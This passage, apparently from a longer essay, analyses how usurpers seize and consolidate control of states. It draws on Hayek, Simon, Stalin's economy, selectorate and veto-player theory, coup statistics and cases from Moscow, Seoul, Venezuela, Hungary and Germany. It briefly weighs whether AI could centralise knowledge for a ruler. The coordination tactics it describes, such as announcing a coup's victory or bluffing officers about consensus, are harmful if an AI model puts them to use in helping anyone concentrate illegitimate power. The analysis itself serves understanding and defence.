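Ownership links are also poor evidence of cooperation. The investment bank Lehman Brothers, one of the fifty most powerful shareholders in the 2007 data, went bankrupt in September 2008, and no other member of the core rescued it. The map shows that a problem at one large financial company could spread quickly to others, and that a few hundred executives could do a great deal if they agreed, though their power would be only economic. Dahl would have called this potential for control and asked for separate evidence that the executives were united.

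### United and divided elites

A usurper is much closer to total control when a cohesive elite runs the institutions, even if all of them remain in place, because winning over that elite brings in many institutions at once. Suppose, for illustration, that ten institutions each have an even chance of giving in. If their leaders decide independently, the chance that all ten give in is 0.5^10, or about one in a thousand. If the leaders always move together, the chance is one in two.

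But unity also makes collective resistance more likely. In the same example, the chance that all ten institutions refuse rises from one in a thousand to one in two. Members of a united elite who are happy with the present arrangement have a lot to lose from a usurper, who can't defeat them one at a time. So a cohesive elite makes total control easier to reach mainly for someone it is willing to accept, such as a president or business leader who already belongs to it. An outsider, such as a colonel with no allies in the elite, might do better against a divided one.

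The American evidence points to an elite that is influential but divided, and it may also be too large to act as one. Biggs (2024), in *Political elites*, a set of lecture slides, puts the elite that Domhoff describes at between 0.5% and 1% of the population, or roughly 1.7 to 3.4 million Americans. That many people can share tastes and interests, but they can't meet to settle a disagreement. In 2025, for example, they disagreed over tariffs, and President Trump imposed broad ones despite opposition from the US Chamber of Commerce, the country's largest business lobby. Mills's inner circle was much smaller and could coordinate more easily, but it was also American. Even if it existed today and agreed on everything, winning it over would not give anyone control of the governments of China or India.

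Divisions within an elite do not always protect against a power grab, since a usurper can offer one faction the chance to ruin another. Rich and well-connected people may also each decide, for their own reasons, that cooperating is safer. But a usurper who favours one faction threatens the others, which already have the money, lawyers and public offices they would need to fight back.

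## Why can even a dictator not decide everything?

A usurper who defeated every rival faction and filled every office in a country would still struggle to control it. One person can't learn enough to make all the important decisions well, and has to rely on others to carry them out. Those people may lie, stall or stage a coup.

### Knowledge that doesn't reach the capital

The argument about knowledge comes from a dispute over whether socialism could work. In 1920 the economist Ludwig von Mises argued that a state that owned every factory and machine would have no market prices for them, and so couldn't tell which uses of them were worth the cost. Oskar Lange and Abba Lerner replied in the 1930s that a planning board with enough information could set prices and production targets. Friedrich Hayek objected in *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945) that no board could ever have that information.

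The main difficulty Hayek had in mind was knowing local facts, such as which ship is about to leave half empty or which warehouse has spare stock. A government can hire chemists and engineers for their scientific knowledge, but many local facts would be out of date by the time they reached the capital. Statistics don't solve the problem, because national totals combine things that differ in place and quality, and a decision may depend on those differences. Some knowledge is also tacit, meaning that people can use it but can't fully explain it. An experienced baker can feel when dough is ready but would struggle to describe that feeling in a report.

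Hayek concluded that planners would have to leave many decisions to the "man on the spot", who could learn from prices what he needed to know about the rest of the economy. In his example, tin becomes scarce, its price rises, and users all over the world economise on it, though hardly any of them know what caused the shortage.

Even if every fact reached the capital, somebody there would still have to think about it. In *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955), Herbert Simon replaced the decision-maker economists had often assumed, who compares all the options and chooses the best, with one who has limited time, attention and ability to calculate. Someone selling a house might settle on an acceptable price and take the first offer that meets it. Comparing every option is often impossible. With 30 legal moves at each turn, a chess player looking eight moves ahead for each side would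 have to consider about 10²⁴ continuations.

A ruler has to get facts to the centre, which is Hayek's problem, and then use them, which is Simon's. Better communications help facts reach the centre but can make them harder to use, because the ruler also has more messages to deal with.

### What Stalin decided

The Soviet Union under Joseph Stalin is a good test of both arguments, because from about 1932 nobody in the leadership could successfully oppose him. In *Allocation under Dictatorship* (2005), the economic historians Paul Gregory and Mark Harrison surveyed what researchers had found in the Soviet archives since 1991. Stalin had enough authority to stop the Great Terror, the mass arrests and executions of 1937–38, with a single memorandum.

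In the 1930s Stalin and the Politburo, the party's top committee of about ten people, tried to steer the economy mainly through three quantities: the investment budget, the grain the state collected from farms, and foreign exchange. They also intervened in many details, including retail prices and the opening of new shops. Between 1930 and 1941 the leadership published almost 4,000 decrees and issued more than 28,000 secret ones, or about seven a day. One Politburo meeting in March 1932 had 171 items on its agenda, so even a ten-hour meeting would have allowed an average of only three and a half minutes for each.

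The leaders delegated most other decisions, creating what Gregory and Harrison call a "nested" dictatorship. Ministers and regional party bosses ruled their own domains much as Stalin ruled the country, and had smaller dictators below them. Gosplan, the state planning agency, controlled much less than Western scholars had assumed. It had only about 900 specialists, and in the early 1930s its most comprehensive calculations covered just thirty raw materials, eight energy sources and four types of machinery. It refused to plan which factory would supply which customer.

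The plans were seldom final. Researchers who searched the ministries' archives found only one approved annual plan, for light industry in 1939. The rest were drafts that almost any superior could change. This let Stalin move resources whenever he liked, but it gave his subordinates a reason to refer everything to him, since he couldn't blame them for decisions they hadn't made. Gregory calls this the "dictator's curse". In September 1933 Stalin told colleagues to settle some matters themselves because their paperwork was "piling up to my chest". A few weeks later he berated them for not following his distribution of tractors exactly.

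Subordinates also distorted the orders they did receive. Ministries hid information from Gosplan, sometimes by claiming that national security required it, and asked for modest targets while imposing tougher ones on their own factories. Factories traded with one another illegally, and in one case someone bartered a suitcase full of cigarettes. Such trade was often the only way to fulfil an order that planners had botched, so the dictatorship partly relied on people breaking its rules. Even Stalin's closest associates did not reliably put his interests first. Sergo Ordzhonikidze pursued disloyal managers as head of the party's control commission, but defended them after Stalin made him minister of heavy industry.

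Severe punishments did not fix this. A 1940 law made twenty minutes' unauthorised absence from work a crime, and quitting a job carried harsher penalties. Yet in 1947 eight ministries recorded almost a third of a million cases of workers deserting their jobs and fewer than 55,000 convictions. Managers needed workers and often covered for them. Stalin's secrecy made matters worse. A case study by Harrison, summarised by the Hoover Institution, describes how labour-camp commanders got higher officials to collude with them in working around the problems secrecy caused. The officials drafted many solutions but adopted none.

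Agriculture is the grimmest example, because it shows that a ruler who can't control a harvest can still do enormous harm. Econlib's study guide *Notes on Hayek's The Use of Knowledge in Society* mentions that some economists consider agriculture the biggest failure of centrally planned economies. One explanation, using Hayek's reasoning, is that good farming depends on soil and weather, which vary from field to field and day to day. When Stalin forced peasants into collective farms, he could dictate how much land they sowed and how much grain they handed over, but not how much grew. Yields collapsed while the state took a larger share, and the famine of 1932–33 killed 5.5 to 6.5 million people. Historians disagree about how far Stalin intended the deaths, and Gregory and Harrison side with those who blame excessive collections, bad weather and planning errors.

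Stalin could reverse any minister's decision, so delegation alone doesn't show that he lacked power. He also almost always beat people who openly opposed him. But he often failed to get the outcomes he wanted, because he didn't know enough or because thousands of people agreed with him and then quietly did something else.

### Could AI bring the knowledge to the centre?

Hayek and Simon were writing about human minds. In *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society*, a chapter for a National Bureau of Economic Research volume, Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025) model what happens if AI relaxes both limits. They assume the AI can do all the cognitive work humans can.

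Brynjolfsson and Hitzig look for the ownership arrangement that produces the largest total surplus. Their simplest model has a headquarters and two local managers, such as the central office of a café chain and the people running two of its cafés. The three first agree on who will own the cafés. Each then puts in effort that no contract can fully specify, such as learning what the neighbourhood likes to eat. Finally, they divide the proceeds according to each party's Shapley value, the average amount that party adds if the three join the business one at a time, in every possible order. Someone who owns a café could do better without the others than someone who owns none, so ownership brings a larger share and a stronger reason to make an effort.

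The answer depends on two numbers. The first, λ, is the factor by which a manager's extra effort becomes more valuable when headquarters directs both cafés together. The second, α, is the fraction of the value of that effort that a manager could get by running one café without headquarters. Central ownership is certain to be better if

λ > 1 + 3α.

If α is 0.2, for example, central ownership wins whenever coordination raises the value of effort by more than 60%. It may also win with a smaller gain.

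Brynjolfsson and Hitzig then represent Hayek's argument by assuming that a café is useless without local knowledge that only its manager can own. Headquarters could own both buildings, but it could use only one if only one manager cooperated. Giving the cafés to the managers strengthens their incentives without changing those of headquarters, so local ownership is always better. AI changes this result if it can turn the managers' knowledge into data that headquarters can own. The knowledge can then move with the café, and the original condition applies again.

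Simon's limit requires a larger chain. If there are *N* managers and headquarters can process information about only *K* of their cafés, central ownership is certain to be better when

λ > (*N*/*K*) × [1 + α(*N* + 1)/(*N* − 1)].

Suppose there are 100 similar cafés and α is still 0.2. If headquarters can handle only ten of them, coordination has to make effort about 12 times as valuable to guarantee that central ownership wins. If AI lets headquarters handle all 100, coordination only has to make effort just over 1.2 times as valuable.

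Some businesses had already moved in this direction with much weaker computers. In the 1980s, Mrs. Fields Cookies used software at its headquarters to tell shop managers when to mix dough and hand out free samples. Walmart linked its shops to head office by satellite, and central managers decided what each shop would stock. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig also report that the four largest firms' share of American retailing rose from under 15% in the 1970s to over 40%. This is weaker evidence, since firms can grow for many reasons and a big firm may still let its branches make decisions.

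Brynjolfsson and Hitzig discuss several forces that favour local decisions. AI could carry knowledge from the centre to the branches as well as from the branches to the centre. It may lack data about rare situations, and a machine that has to react in milliseconds can't wait for a distant controller. Laws may also keep some decisions with local people, or the public may prefer a human judge. But they expect the cases that favour local control to become a smaller share of the economy as AI improves.

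Their model fits a café chain better than a dictatorship, because its managers can cooperate only when headquarters takes part. Soviet managers constantly cooperated without it. The model also leaves out lying. Stalin's subordinates often had the facts he needed and good reasons to hide them, and an AI system that learned from their reports would learn the falsehoods too. Cameras, sensors and payment records could let a dictator bypass some subordinates, which may matter more than any improvement in planning. The model therefore gives good reason to expect AI to make central control easier, but only weak reason to expect that a single headquarters could run a country.

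### The people a dictator needs

A perfectly informed ruler would still need soldiers, police and officials, at least until AI could replace them. *The Logic of Political Survival* (Bueno de Mesquita, Smith, Siverson and Morrow, 2003) builds a general theory around this dependence. It calls the people with some say in choosing a leader the selectorate, and those among them whose support the leader needs to stay in power the winning coalition. In a democracy the winning coalition might be around half of the voters, while in a military dictatorship it might be a few dozen officers.

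A leader with a small coalition can buy support with money and jobs. As the coalition grows, providing things that benefit everybody, such as roads and courts, becomes cheaper than paying each supporter. Supporters are most loyal when the coalition is small and the selectorate is large, because they are easy to replace. Suppose a challenger needs 100 supporters and might choose any of 100,000 people. Someone who deserts the current ruler has about a one in a thousand chance of a place in the next coalition. If there are only 200 candidates, the chance is one in two, and desertion is much more tempting.

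The theory is controversial. Kevin Clarke and Randall Stone argued in 2008 that much of its statistical support disappears when researchers control properly for democracy. But its basic premise, that every ruler needs somebody's support, is hard to dispute. Geddes, Wright and Frantz (2018), in *How Dictatorships Work*, use the same reasoning to explain why dictators so often discard the people who helped them seize power. Dictators must give supporters money and influence, so they want only as much support as they need to survive. After taking over the courts, the police and the tax system, a ruler needs fewer allies but still needs some.

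Those allies are dangerous. In *The Politics of Authoritarian Rule*, Svolik (2012) counted the dictators who lost power by unconstitutional means between 1946 and 2008, and could determine what happened to 303 of them.

| How they lost power | Dictators | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Insiders removed them | 205 | 68% |
| A popular uprising removed them | 32 | 11% |
| They stepped down under public pressure to democratise | 30 | 10% |
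| Someone assassinated them | 20 | 7% |
| A foreign power intervened | 16 | 5% |

Svolik defines insiders as members of the ruler's inner circle, the government or the forces of repression, so the 205 cases include palace intrigues as well as military coups. The count leaves out rulers who died naturally in office, as the most secure dictators are especially likely to do, and those who left through an election, a ruling body's vote or hereditary succession. It therefore doesn't show that two-thirds of all dictators fall to insiders. Insiders sometimes matter in the other categories too. Nicolae Ceaușescu of Romania fell to a popular uprising in 1989, but only after his army refused to keep using force against the crowds.

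Svolik explains these removals by the lack of any independent authority in a dictatorship. If the ruler breaks a promise to share power, no court will enforce it, so the allies' only effective deterrent is the threat to remove the ruler. Where this threat still works, he calls the regime a contested autocracy. But rebellion is risky, and allies who aren't sure it would succeed may let the ruler take a little more power, which makes the next rebellion harder. After several successful power grabs, the ruler may become an established autocrat, whom the allies can no longer credibly threaten. Svolik expects this to be rare, because each power grab could provoke a rebellion that removes the ruler.

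Leaders in the same office can therefore have very different amounts of power. Stalin was an established autocrat after his purges and ruled until he died of a stroke. Nikita Khrushchev later led the same party, and his colleagues removed him in 1964. Ruling councils and politburos can help allies notice when a leader is overreaching, but Svolik argues that they restrain only leaders whom the allies could remove. His example is China, where term limits and collective decision-making bound Jiang Zemin and Hu Jintao but not Mao Zedong or Deng Xiaoping. The removal of the presidential term limit under Xi Jinping, six years after Svolik's book, fits this argument.

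Even an established autocrat needs ordinary people to work. Stalin wanted to invest as much as possible, which meant keeping workers poor, but he paid close attention to their supplies of food and goods and personally sent more to cities where productivity was falling. The Politburo also cut its investment budgets in 1933 and 1937, which Gregory and Harrison interpret as an attempt to avoid pushing workers into slowdowns or revolt. Forced labour did not solve the problem. By 1950 the camps had one guard for every ten inmates, and the officials who ran them had concluded that they did not pay for themselves.

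### How far dictators get

Geddes and colleagues have measured how much power dictators hold over the rest of their regimes. For each year from 1946 to 2010, they recorded eight signs of personal control:

- the dictator controls the security police
- the dictator has created a loyal paramilitary force
- the dictator chooses the ruling party's leadership
- that leadership merely approves the dictator's decisions
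- the dictator controls appointments to high office
- the dictator has founded a new party to support the regime
- the dictator promotes officers for loyalty or group membership
- the dictator imprisons or kills officers without a fair trial

A statistical model combines these signs into a score between 0 and 1, accounting for how rare each sign is and how strongly it indicates personal power.

Most dictators start with low scores for personal power. Many then gain power at their allies' expense, especially if those allies belong to competing factions that the dictator can bargain with separately. Dictators whose scores were in the top third during their first three years stayed in office for 14.7 years on average, compared with 7.8 years for those in the bottom third. This doesn't prove that concentrating power prolongs a dictator's rule, since having weak allies could make it easier both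 to concentrate power and to stay in office.

Scores also vary widely between similar regimes. *The North Korean Autocracy in Comparative Perspective* (Song and Wright, 2018) compared three communist states using a ten-item version of the index. North Korea under Kim Il-sung and China at the height of Mao's power both scored well above the average dictatorship. Vietnam usually scored below the average, reaching it only under Lê Duẩn in the decade after the Vietnam War. Mao's power declined before he died, while Kim kept his and passed it to his son.

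Personal power varies in democracies too. *How Personalist Politics Is Changing Democracies*, by Frantz and colleagues, finds that it has risen in recent years and that a leader starting a new party is an important warning sign.

Control of a state is a matter of degree. A usurper may hold the highest office and still need colleagues' consent for most decisions, and few rulers have gained as much power as Stalin or Kim. Even a score of 1 would not mean that a dictator decided everything, because the index measures power over other members of the regime, not success in getting things done. Fear can increase a dictator's power over the regime while making it harder to get things done. The economist Ronald Wintrobe called this the dictator's dilemma in *The Political Economy of Dictatorship* (1998). The more people fear a ruler, the less the ruler can trust what they say. During Mao's Great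 Leap Forward, which began in 1958, officials reported hugely inflated harvests, and the state took grain that the countryside could not spare. Tens of millions of people died in the famine that followed.

Kim also depended on foreigners. Soviet occupation forces put him in charge of North Korea's security and let him build its army. When that army faced total defeat in 1950, he had to accept Chinese troops, whose commanders then took joint control of the war.

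## What must follow the capture of one institution before a whole state is controlled?

Stalin and Kim took years to build their power. Someone who has just seized a palace or cancelled an election still has to bring the other institutions under control, a process known as consolidation. The order usually depends on how quickly each institution could undo the takeover.

The armed forces come first because they could end a takeover within hours. They don't have to help the usurper, but they must stay out of the way. The legislature and the courts come next. A legislature can remove a leader or refuse money, and judges can rule that the takeover is illegal, which gives soldiers and officials a respectable reason to disobey. President Kais Saied of Tunisia suspended parliament in July 2021 and later dissolved the council that oversaw the judges. Filling these bodies with supporters is often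 better for the usurper than closing them, because the supporters can make every later step legal.

Regional governments are mainly an obstacle where they have their own police and taxes. Newspapers and broadcasters can let opponents know that they aren't alone. The central bank and large companies are less urgent, but a ruler who controls the bank can print money to pay soldiers, and companies can fund an opposition or shut down production. The ruler usually brings allies under control last, because they are useful for all the earlier steps. Svolik's count of fallen dictators suggests that allies are the most dangerous group once everyone else has given in.

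The later steps may not be hard. Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, said in episode 46 of the podcast AXRP that once everyone in a country recognises the new ruler, only details remain. But he also mentioned a military government in Ghana that eventually gave way to a more democratic one because so many people refused to cooperate with it.

### Counting vetoes

The political scientist George Tsebelis developed a way to count veto players, the people and bodies that can actually block a change. In *Veto Players and Institutional Analysis* (2000), he counts the Greek parliament as one veto player and the American House, Senate and president as three. A party can also be a veto player if a governing coalition needs its votes.

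Suppose a tax rate is 30%. One party wants 40% and another wants 50%, and each will accept any rate that is closer to its ideal than 30% is. The first accepts anything between 30% and 50%, and the second accepts anything between 30% and 70%, so they can agree on any rate between 30% and 50%. A veto for a third party that wants 45% would rule out none of these rates, because that party accepts anything between 30% and 60%. Tsebelis calls such a party "absorbed". If the third party wanted 20% instead, it would accept only rates between 10% and 30%, and the three could not agree on any change.

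An extra institution therefore makes change harder only if the people who run it want something different. If one disciplined party wins the presidency and both chambers of a legislature, Tsebelis (2002) counts one veto player where the constitution lists three. "Institutions are like shells," he writes in *Veto Players*, and what they produce depends on who occupies them. A usurper can remove a veto by replacing the people in an institution without abolishing it.

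The theory describes how people make laws, but a usurper may break them. Tsebelis leaves courts and army officers out of the basic count of veto players because their power to block policy varies widely between countries, yet they are often what a usurper has most reason to fear. A legislature's veto also does little to stop a usurper if officials obey decrees it never approved. Vetoes protect whatever rules are in force, so after a ruler has rewritten the constitution, the remaining veto players can make it hard for anyone else to change it back.

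Having many veto players may even encourage power grabs. Tsebelis argues that when the players in a presidential system block each other so often that problems go unsolved, a military regime may replace the system. A country with many veto players could then suffer more attempts than a country with few, even if each attempt had to capture more institutions to control the state.

### Why a small force can win

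Counting vetoes doesn't help much in understanding the first few hours of a coup, when the outcome depends on what soldiers do. For *Seizing power* (2014), Naunihal Singh drew on 300 hours of interviews with participants and on data about 471 coup attempts between 1950 and 2000. Singh thinks a coup most resembles a coordination game, in which the players care most about making the same choice as everyone else. Officers don't want to fire on their compatriots or sacrifice their soldiers to a lost cause, and they could be killed if they end up on the losing side. Other researchers had instead treated a coup as a battle, which the stronger or more skilful side wins, or as a kind of election among officers, which the more popular side wins.

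A small calculation with invented numbers shows how this works. An officer who prefers the government might value a government victory at 10 after staying loyal, a coup victory at 6 after joining it, and being on the losing side at 0. If *p* is the officer's estimate of the chance that the coup will succeed, joining is worth 6*p* and staying loyal is worth 10(1 − *p*). The officer does better by joining when

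6*p* > 10(1 − *p*),

which means when *p* is above 62.5%. For an officer who prefers the coup, with the 10 and the 6 swapped, the threshold is 37.5%. So opinions do matter, but if the plotters can convince both officers that the coup has a 70% chance, both will join, and then the chance really will be higher.

This is why a minority can win. Davidson told AXRP that a tenth of an army might be enough, even if most of the other soldiers backed the government, as long as they didn't know that about each other. Plotters seize radio stations for the same reason. Singh in effect advises them to use the airtime to announce that they have already won, rather than to explain why they deserve to. Another tactic is to gather the senior commanders, tell them that everyone there has agreed to the coup, and see whether anyone objects. Generals, unlike lieutenants, can call such a meeting, which helps explain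 why coups led by senior officers succeed more often.

Singh goes further and argues that ideology and civilians hardly affect the outcome. *The Not-So-Secret Ingredients of Military Coups* (Orbach, 2017) accepts the coordination theory but disputes this claim. When German officers tried to overthrow Hitler in July 1944, both sides assumed that soldiers would not follow anyone against him while he lived, so the plot collapsed once it was clear he had survived. In Tokyo in February 1936, rebel officers seemed to be winning over some undecided generals until the emperor ordered the army to put them down. He commanded very few troops in practice, but nobody expected the rest of the army to defy him.

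These cases are easier to fit into Singh's theory than Orbach suggests, because a shared belief about who has the right to give orders is an obvious source of officers' expectations about one another. Singh's claim about broadcasting is harder to defend. In Turkey in 2016, plotters captured the state broadcaster and still lost, partly because President Erdoğan could address the nation through an aide's phone. Beth Rabinowitz gives an older example in her review for The Strategy Bridge, *#Reviewing Seizing Power*. In 1967, plotters in Ghana controlled the message, but loyal middle-ranking officers arrested them. She also suspects that it may be easier for plotters to send a convincing message when the government is already unpopular. Seven of Singh's eight detailed cases come from Ghana, so his theory may fit some armies better than others.

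### How often the first step works

Ordinary coups succeed about half the time. The best-known count, by the political scientists Powell and Thyne, covers illegal and overt attempts by soldiers or other members of the state elite to unseat the sitting leader. *Coups and Regimes* tabulates their data up to October 2024. In late 2025, officers took power in Madagascar and Guinea-Bissau and failed in Benin, according to an allAfrica article by Salah Ben Hammou and Jonathan Powell. Adding these three attempts leaves the success rate at 50%. Powell and Thyne have since listed another attempt, in Niger on 29 August 2026. The Cline Center's *Coup d'État Project*, which uses a different definition, gives a slightly higher rate.

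Leaders who already hold office do better. John Chin and Joe Wright, describing their data in Asia Times in 2024, count self-coups by elected leaders. In *Coups and Autocoups*, Zhu counts attempts by leaders of any kind to stay in office beyond their constitutional term.

| Source | What it counts | Attempts | Successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Coups and Regimes*, using Powell and Thyne's data | Coups, 1950 to October 2024 | 491 | 245 (50%) |
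| Cline Center | Coups, 1945 to early 2026, without 281 conspiracies | 880 | 472 (54%) |
| Asia Times (Chin and Wright) | Self-coups by elected leaders, 1945 to 2024 | 46 | More than 80% |
| Zhu | Leaders overstaying their terms, 1945 to 2023 | 83 | 64 (77%) |

All these rates probably overstate how often a randomly chosen general or president would succeed if they tried. People usually attempt a takeover when they think it will work, and many plots end before anyone notices them. Counting the Cline Center's 281 conspiracies as failures lowers its success rate from 54% to 41%.

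The definitions of success are also generous. Powell and Thyne require the perpetrators to hold power for only seven days. Zhu counts leaders as successful if they stay in office, which may be much less than controlling the state. His largest category, with 37 of the 83 attempts, is leaders who changed the rules to allow their own re-election. It includes Fernando Henrique Cardoso of Brazil, who served a second term and then left, which few people would call a power grab. Goldsmith (2024), in *Power Grabs from the Top*, instead counts sudden, illegal attacks by leaders on the institutions that restrain them and finds 147 such self-coups between 1950 and 2022, so even the number of attempts depends heavily on the definition.

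In Zhu's data, all ten leaders who tried to abolish term limits succeeded, as did all seven who tried to become leader for life, while all three who refused to accept an election result failed. Zhu's explanation is that only leaders who already dominate the courts, the legislature and the security forces attempt the most blatant changes. In these cases, the leaders had consolidated most of their power before the attempt recorded in the dataset.

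Zhu also used a standard index to track how democratic each country's institutions were afterwards. The score typically fell sharply after an ordinary coup and returned to its old level within two years, but it kept declining over the same period after a leader overstayed. Many officers who can seize a government apparently can't or don't want to remake the state. However, about four in five coups happen in countries that weren't democracies, so a return to the old score may only mean a return to the old kind of dictatorship. Bjørnskov and Voigt (2026), in *Coups and Constitutional Change*, find that a new constitution follows 42% of successful coups. Some recent coup leaders are also staying longer. Ben Hammou and Powell point out on allAfrica that Africa's current military rulers have often delayed elections or stood in them, with little punishment from abroad.

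### Moscow and Seoul

On 18 August 1991, senior Soviet officials detained President Mikhail Gorbachev at his holiday home in Crimea. The group included the vice-president, the prime minister, the defence and interior ministers and the head of the KGB, the security service. Together they formally commanded almost every armed man in the country. The next morning they declared a state of emergency and sent tanks into Moscow, but by 21 August they had given up.

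The main resistance came from Boris Yeltsin, elected in June as president of Russia, the largest of the fifteen Soviet republics. Yeltsin had few troops, but he stayed in the Russian parliament building, called the coup illegal and attracted large crowds. Most leaders of the other republics waited to see who would win. In Singh's account, which Orbach summarises, Yeltsin's side persuaded the public and the army that the plotters were feeble old men whose soldiers were deserting them. Much of this was untrue, but the plotters came to doubt that their troops would obey, and at the last moment they cancelled an attack on the parliament.

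The coup is hard to reconcile with the view that capturing the top of the armed forces is enough. It is also hard to reconcile with Singh's finding about rank, since the plotters were among the most senior officials in the country. They had failed to arrest Yeltsin, who gave the undecided a visible alternative.

South Korea's president, Yoon Suk Yeol, failed even faster. He declared martial law at 10:27 p.m. on 3 December 2024, after the opposition had used its National Assembly majority for months to block his agenda. His decree, quoted in the Australian Institute of International Affairs' *2024 Martial Law Crisis in South Korea and Democratic Resilience*, banned all political activity, including the assembly's, and put the media under military command. Special forces went to the parliament building, where staff obstructed them inside while a crowd gathered outside.

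South Korea's constitution requires a president to lift martial law if a majority of all 300 members of the assembly demand it. Shortly after 1 a.m., the 190 members who had got into the chamber all voted to end it. Asia Times reports that 18 of them belonged to Yoon's party. Yoon backed down at about 4:30 a.m., six hours after declaring martial law.

*Making Sense of South Korea's Senseless Martial Law Declaration* concludes that the country's democracy "barely survived", and the vote count supports this. The motion needed 151 votes, and the assembly could not have passed it that night if soldiers had kept another 40 members out of the building. The army initially obeyed Yoon's orders, but the soldiers at the assembly did not use enough force to stop the vote. GIGA, a German research institute, notes that scholars think a self-coup can't succeed without at least tacit support from the security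 forces. In Singh's terms, every officer learned from the vote at the same moment that the president was losing.

Dealing with Yoon himself took much longer. An attempt to impeach him failed on 7 December because most of his party boycotted the vote (Lee and Yang, 2024, *South Korea shook a presidential power grab*). The assembly impeached him a week later. His bodyguards turned investigators away in early January, and police could not detain him until 15 January. The Constitutional Court unanimously removed him from office on 4 April 2025, and in February 2026 a Seoul court sentenced him to life imprisonment for leading an insurrection.

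### Venezuela and Hungary

Hugo Chávez tried both kinds of power grab, first a coup and then a takeover from elected office. In 1992, as a lieutenant colonel, he led a failed coup in Venezuela. Singh blames the failure on a garbled message, according to The Strategy Bridge. Chávez was later elected president and took office in February 1999. He had voters approve an assembly to write a new constitution, and his supporters won more than 90% of its seats. The assembly quickly took over most of the powers of Congress and began dismissing judges. Congress protested, but the Supreme Court accepted the assembly's authority. The new constitution took effect before the end of the year.

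Other bodies resisted for much longer. In April 2002 military officers and business leaders removed Chávez and replaced him with the head of the main business federation. The new president dissolved the legislature and the Supreme Court on his first day, which alienated some of the officers who had backed him, and Chávez returned to power within about two days. The new government did not last long enough to meet Powell and Thyne's seven-day rule, and *Coups and Regimes* lists no successful coup in Venezuela among 13 attempts since 1950. Managers and workers at the state oil company then went on strike for two months. Chávez outlasted the strike and dismissed about 18,000 people.

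These defeats helped Chávez consolidate power. He could now remove the officers and managers who had shown they were against him and replace them with supporters. Timoneda and colleagues find that dictators, too, often concentrate power rapidly after surviving a coup attempt. In 2004 Chávez's majority in the legislature added twelve judges to the twenty on the Supreme Court. The opposition boycotted the legislative election of 2005, so his allies took every seat. Voters rejected a package of constitutional changes in 2007, but in 2009 they approved the abolition of term limits.

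Nicolás Maduro succeeded Chávez in 2013, and the opposition won control of the legislature in 2015. The Supreme Court blocked most of what the new majority tried to do, and in 2017, eighteen years after Chávez took office, a new assembly full of Maduro's supporters took over the legislature's powers. Baturo and Tolstrup's *Incumbent takeovers* treats Venezuela as one long takeover that began in a democracy and continued in a dictatorship, which is a reason not to study the two kinds of country separately. The regime no longer depended on one leader by the time American forces captured Maduro in January 2026, and his vice-president, Delcy Rodríguez, replaced him.

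Viktor Orbán had an easier start in Hungary. In April 2010 his party, Fidesz, won just over half of the vote and about two-thirds of the seats in parliament, enough to change the constitution. Hungary has a single chamber and a largely ceremonial president, so by Tsebelis's rules Fidesz was now the only veto player. The courts were the main remaining check. Fidesz changed how parliament nominated constitutional judges, added four seats to the court and limited its power over budget laws. It adopted a new constitution in 2011 and rewrote the electoral system. In 2012 it lowered judges' retirement age from 70 to 62, which removed many of the most senior judges. The EU's highest court ruled against the change later that year, but by then the government had filled many of the posts.

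An ally of Orbán became governor of the central bank in 2013. In 2018, businesspeople friendly to Orbán donated more than 400 media outlets to a single foundation. None of this required soldiers, and Chin and Wright would not classify most of it as a self-coup, because parliament changed the law legally. The new constitution also required a two-thirds majority to change many ordinary policies, such as the rules on the judiciary. If another party had won a narrow majority, vetoes and Fidesz appointees would have repeatedly obstructed it.

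Some institutions remained outside Orbán's control. The opposition won Budapest's city hall in 2019, and the EU froze billions of euros of funding over concerns about corruption and the courts. The electoral system and most of the media favoured Orbán, but voters could still remove him, and in April 2026 they did. Péter Magyar, a Fidesz insider until he broke with the party in 2024, led his new party, Tisza, to more than two-thirds of the seats. Orbán conceded, and Magyar became prime minister with enough seats to amend the constitution that Fidesz had written.

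Speaking to AXRP before this election, Davidson called Hungary perhaps the best recent example of democratic backsliding. The result doesn't contradict his view of the previous sixteen years, but it shows that Orbán had not completed the takeover. Most of the institutions gave way within about three years, but votes were still counted honestly enough for him to lose, and an electoral system that gave the largest party extra seats helped his opponent as much as it had helped him.

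### Germany

Power can be consolidated quickly even in a state with many institutions, as it was in Germany in 1933. Germany had seventeen states with their own governments and police, an elected parliament and president, independent judges, and an army loyal to its own commanders. It also had strong trade unions, hundreds of newspapers and several large political parties. When President Paul von Hindenburg appointed Adolf Hitler chancellor on 30 January 1933, only two other Nazis joined the cabinet, and the conservatives who held most of the other posts expected to control him.

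The president could rule by emergency decree, and he usually signed the decrees the chancellor gave him. On 28 February, the day after a fire in the parliament building, Hindenburg signed a decree that suspended civil liberties and let the national government take over the powers of the states. Within two weeks of the national election on 5 March, Nazis were in charge of the remaining state governments. In most cases they organised street disorder, and the interior minister then appointed a commissioner to restore order. The states had their own police, but the national government could legally put someone else in command of them.

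Prussia contained about three-fifths of Germany's people. In July 1932, Franz von Papen, then chancellor, had used an emergency decree to remove its elected government, completing one of the hardest steps for the Nazis six months before they took office. Hermann Göring was therefore able to take over Prussia's police, the largest force in the country, as soon as the Nazis entered the cabinet.

On 23 March, parliament passed the Enabling Act, which let Hitler's cabinet make laws, including unconstitutional ones, without parliament or the president. The act needed the support of two-thirds of the deputies present. According to the United States Holocaust Memorial Museum's *The Enabling Act*, the Nazis kept all 81 Communists and 26 of the 120 Social Democrats from taking their seats. Armed Nazis surrounded the building. The Anne Frank House's *The Enabling Act* reports a vote of 444 to 94, with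 only the Social Democrats against.

The exclusions mattered less than they seem to. The 444 votes in favour were more than two-thirds of the full parliament of 647, so the act could have passed even if every absent deputy had attended and voted against it. But Hitler's coalition had only 340 seats, equal to 63% of the votes cast that day, so the act would have failed if every other party had opposed it. The largest party that gave way was the Catholic Centre Party, which did so in return for a promise to respect the Church, according to the online archive German History in Documents and Images. Fear must have played a part too, since the deputies had seen what happened to the Communists.

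After the Enabling Act passed, any one institution had almost no chance of resisting successfully. A new president of the central bank had taken office a few days before the vote. The government purged the civil service in April and seized the trade unions' offices on 2 May. By mid-July it had banned the other parties or frightened them into dissolving themselves. German History in Documents and Images' *Adolf Hitler at the Lectern in the Kroll Opera House* notes that parliament survived, filled entirely with Nazis, mainly to make the regime look legitimate. The act guaranteed the survival of the upper house, which represented the states, but Hitler abolished it in February 1934. The courts were independent enough to object to some of this, but the United States Holocaust Memorial Museum says that judges regarded the government as legitimate and so did not challenge the act.

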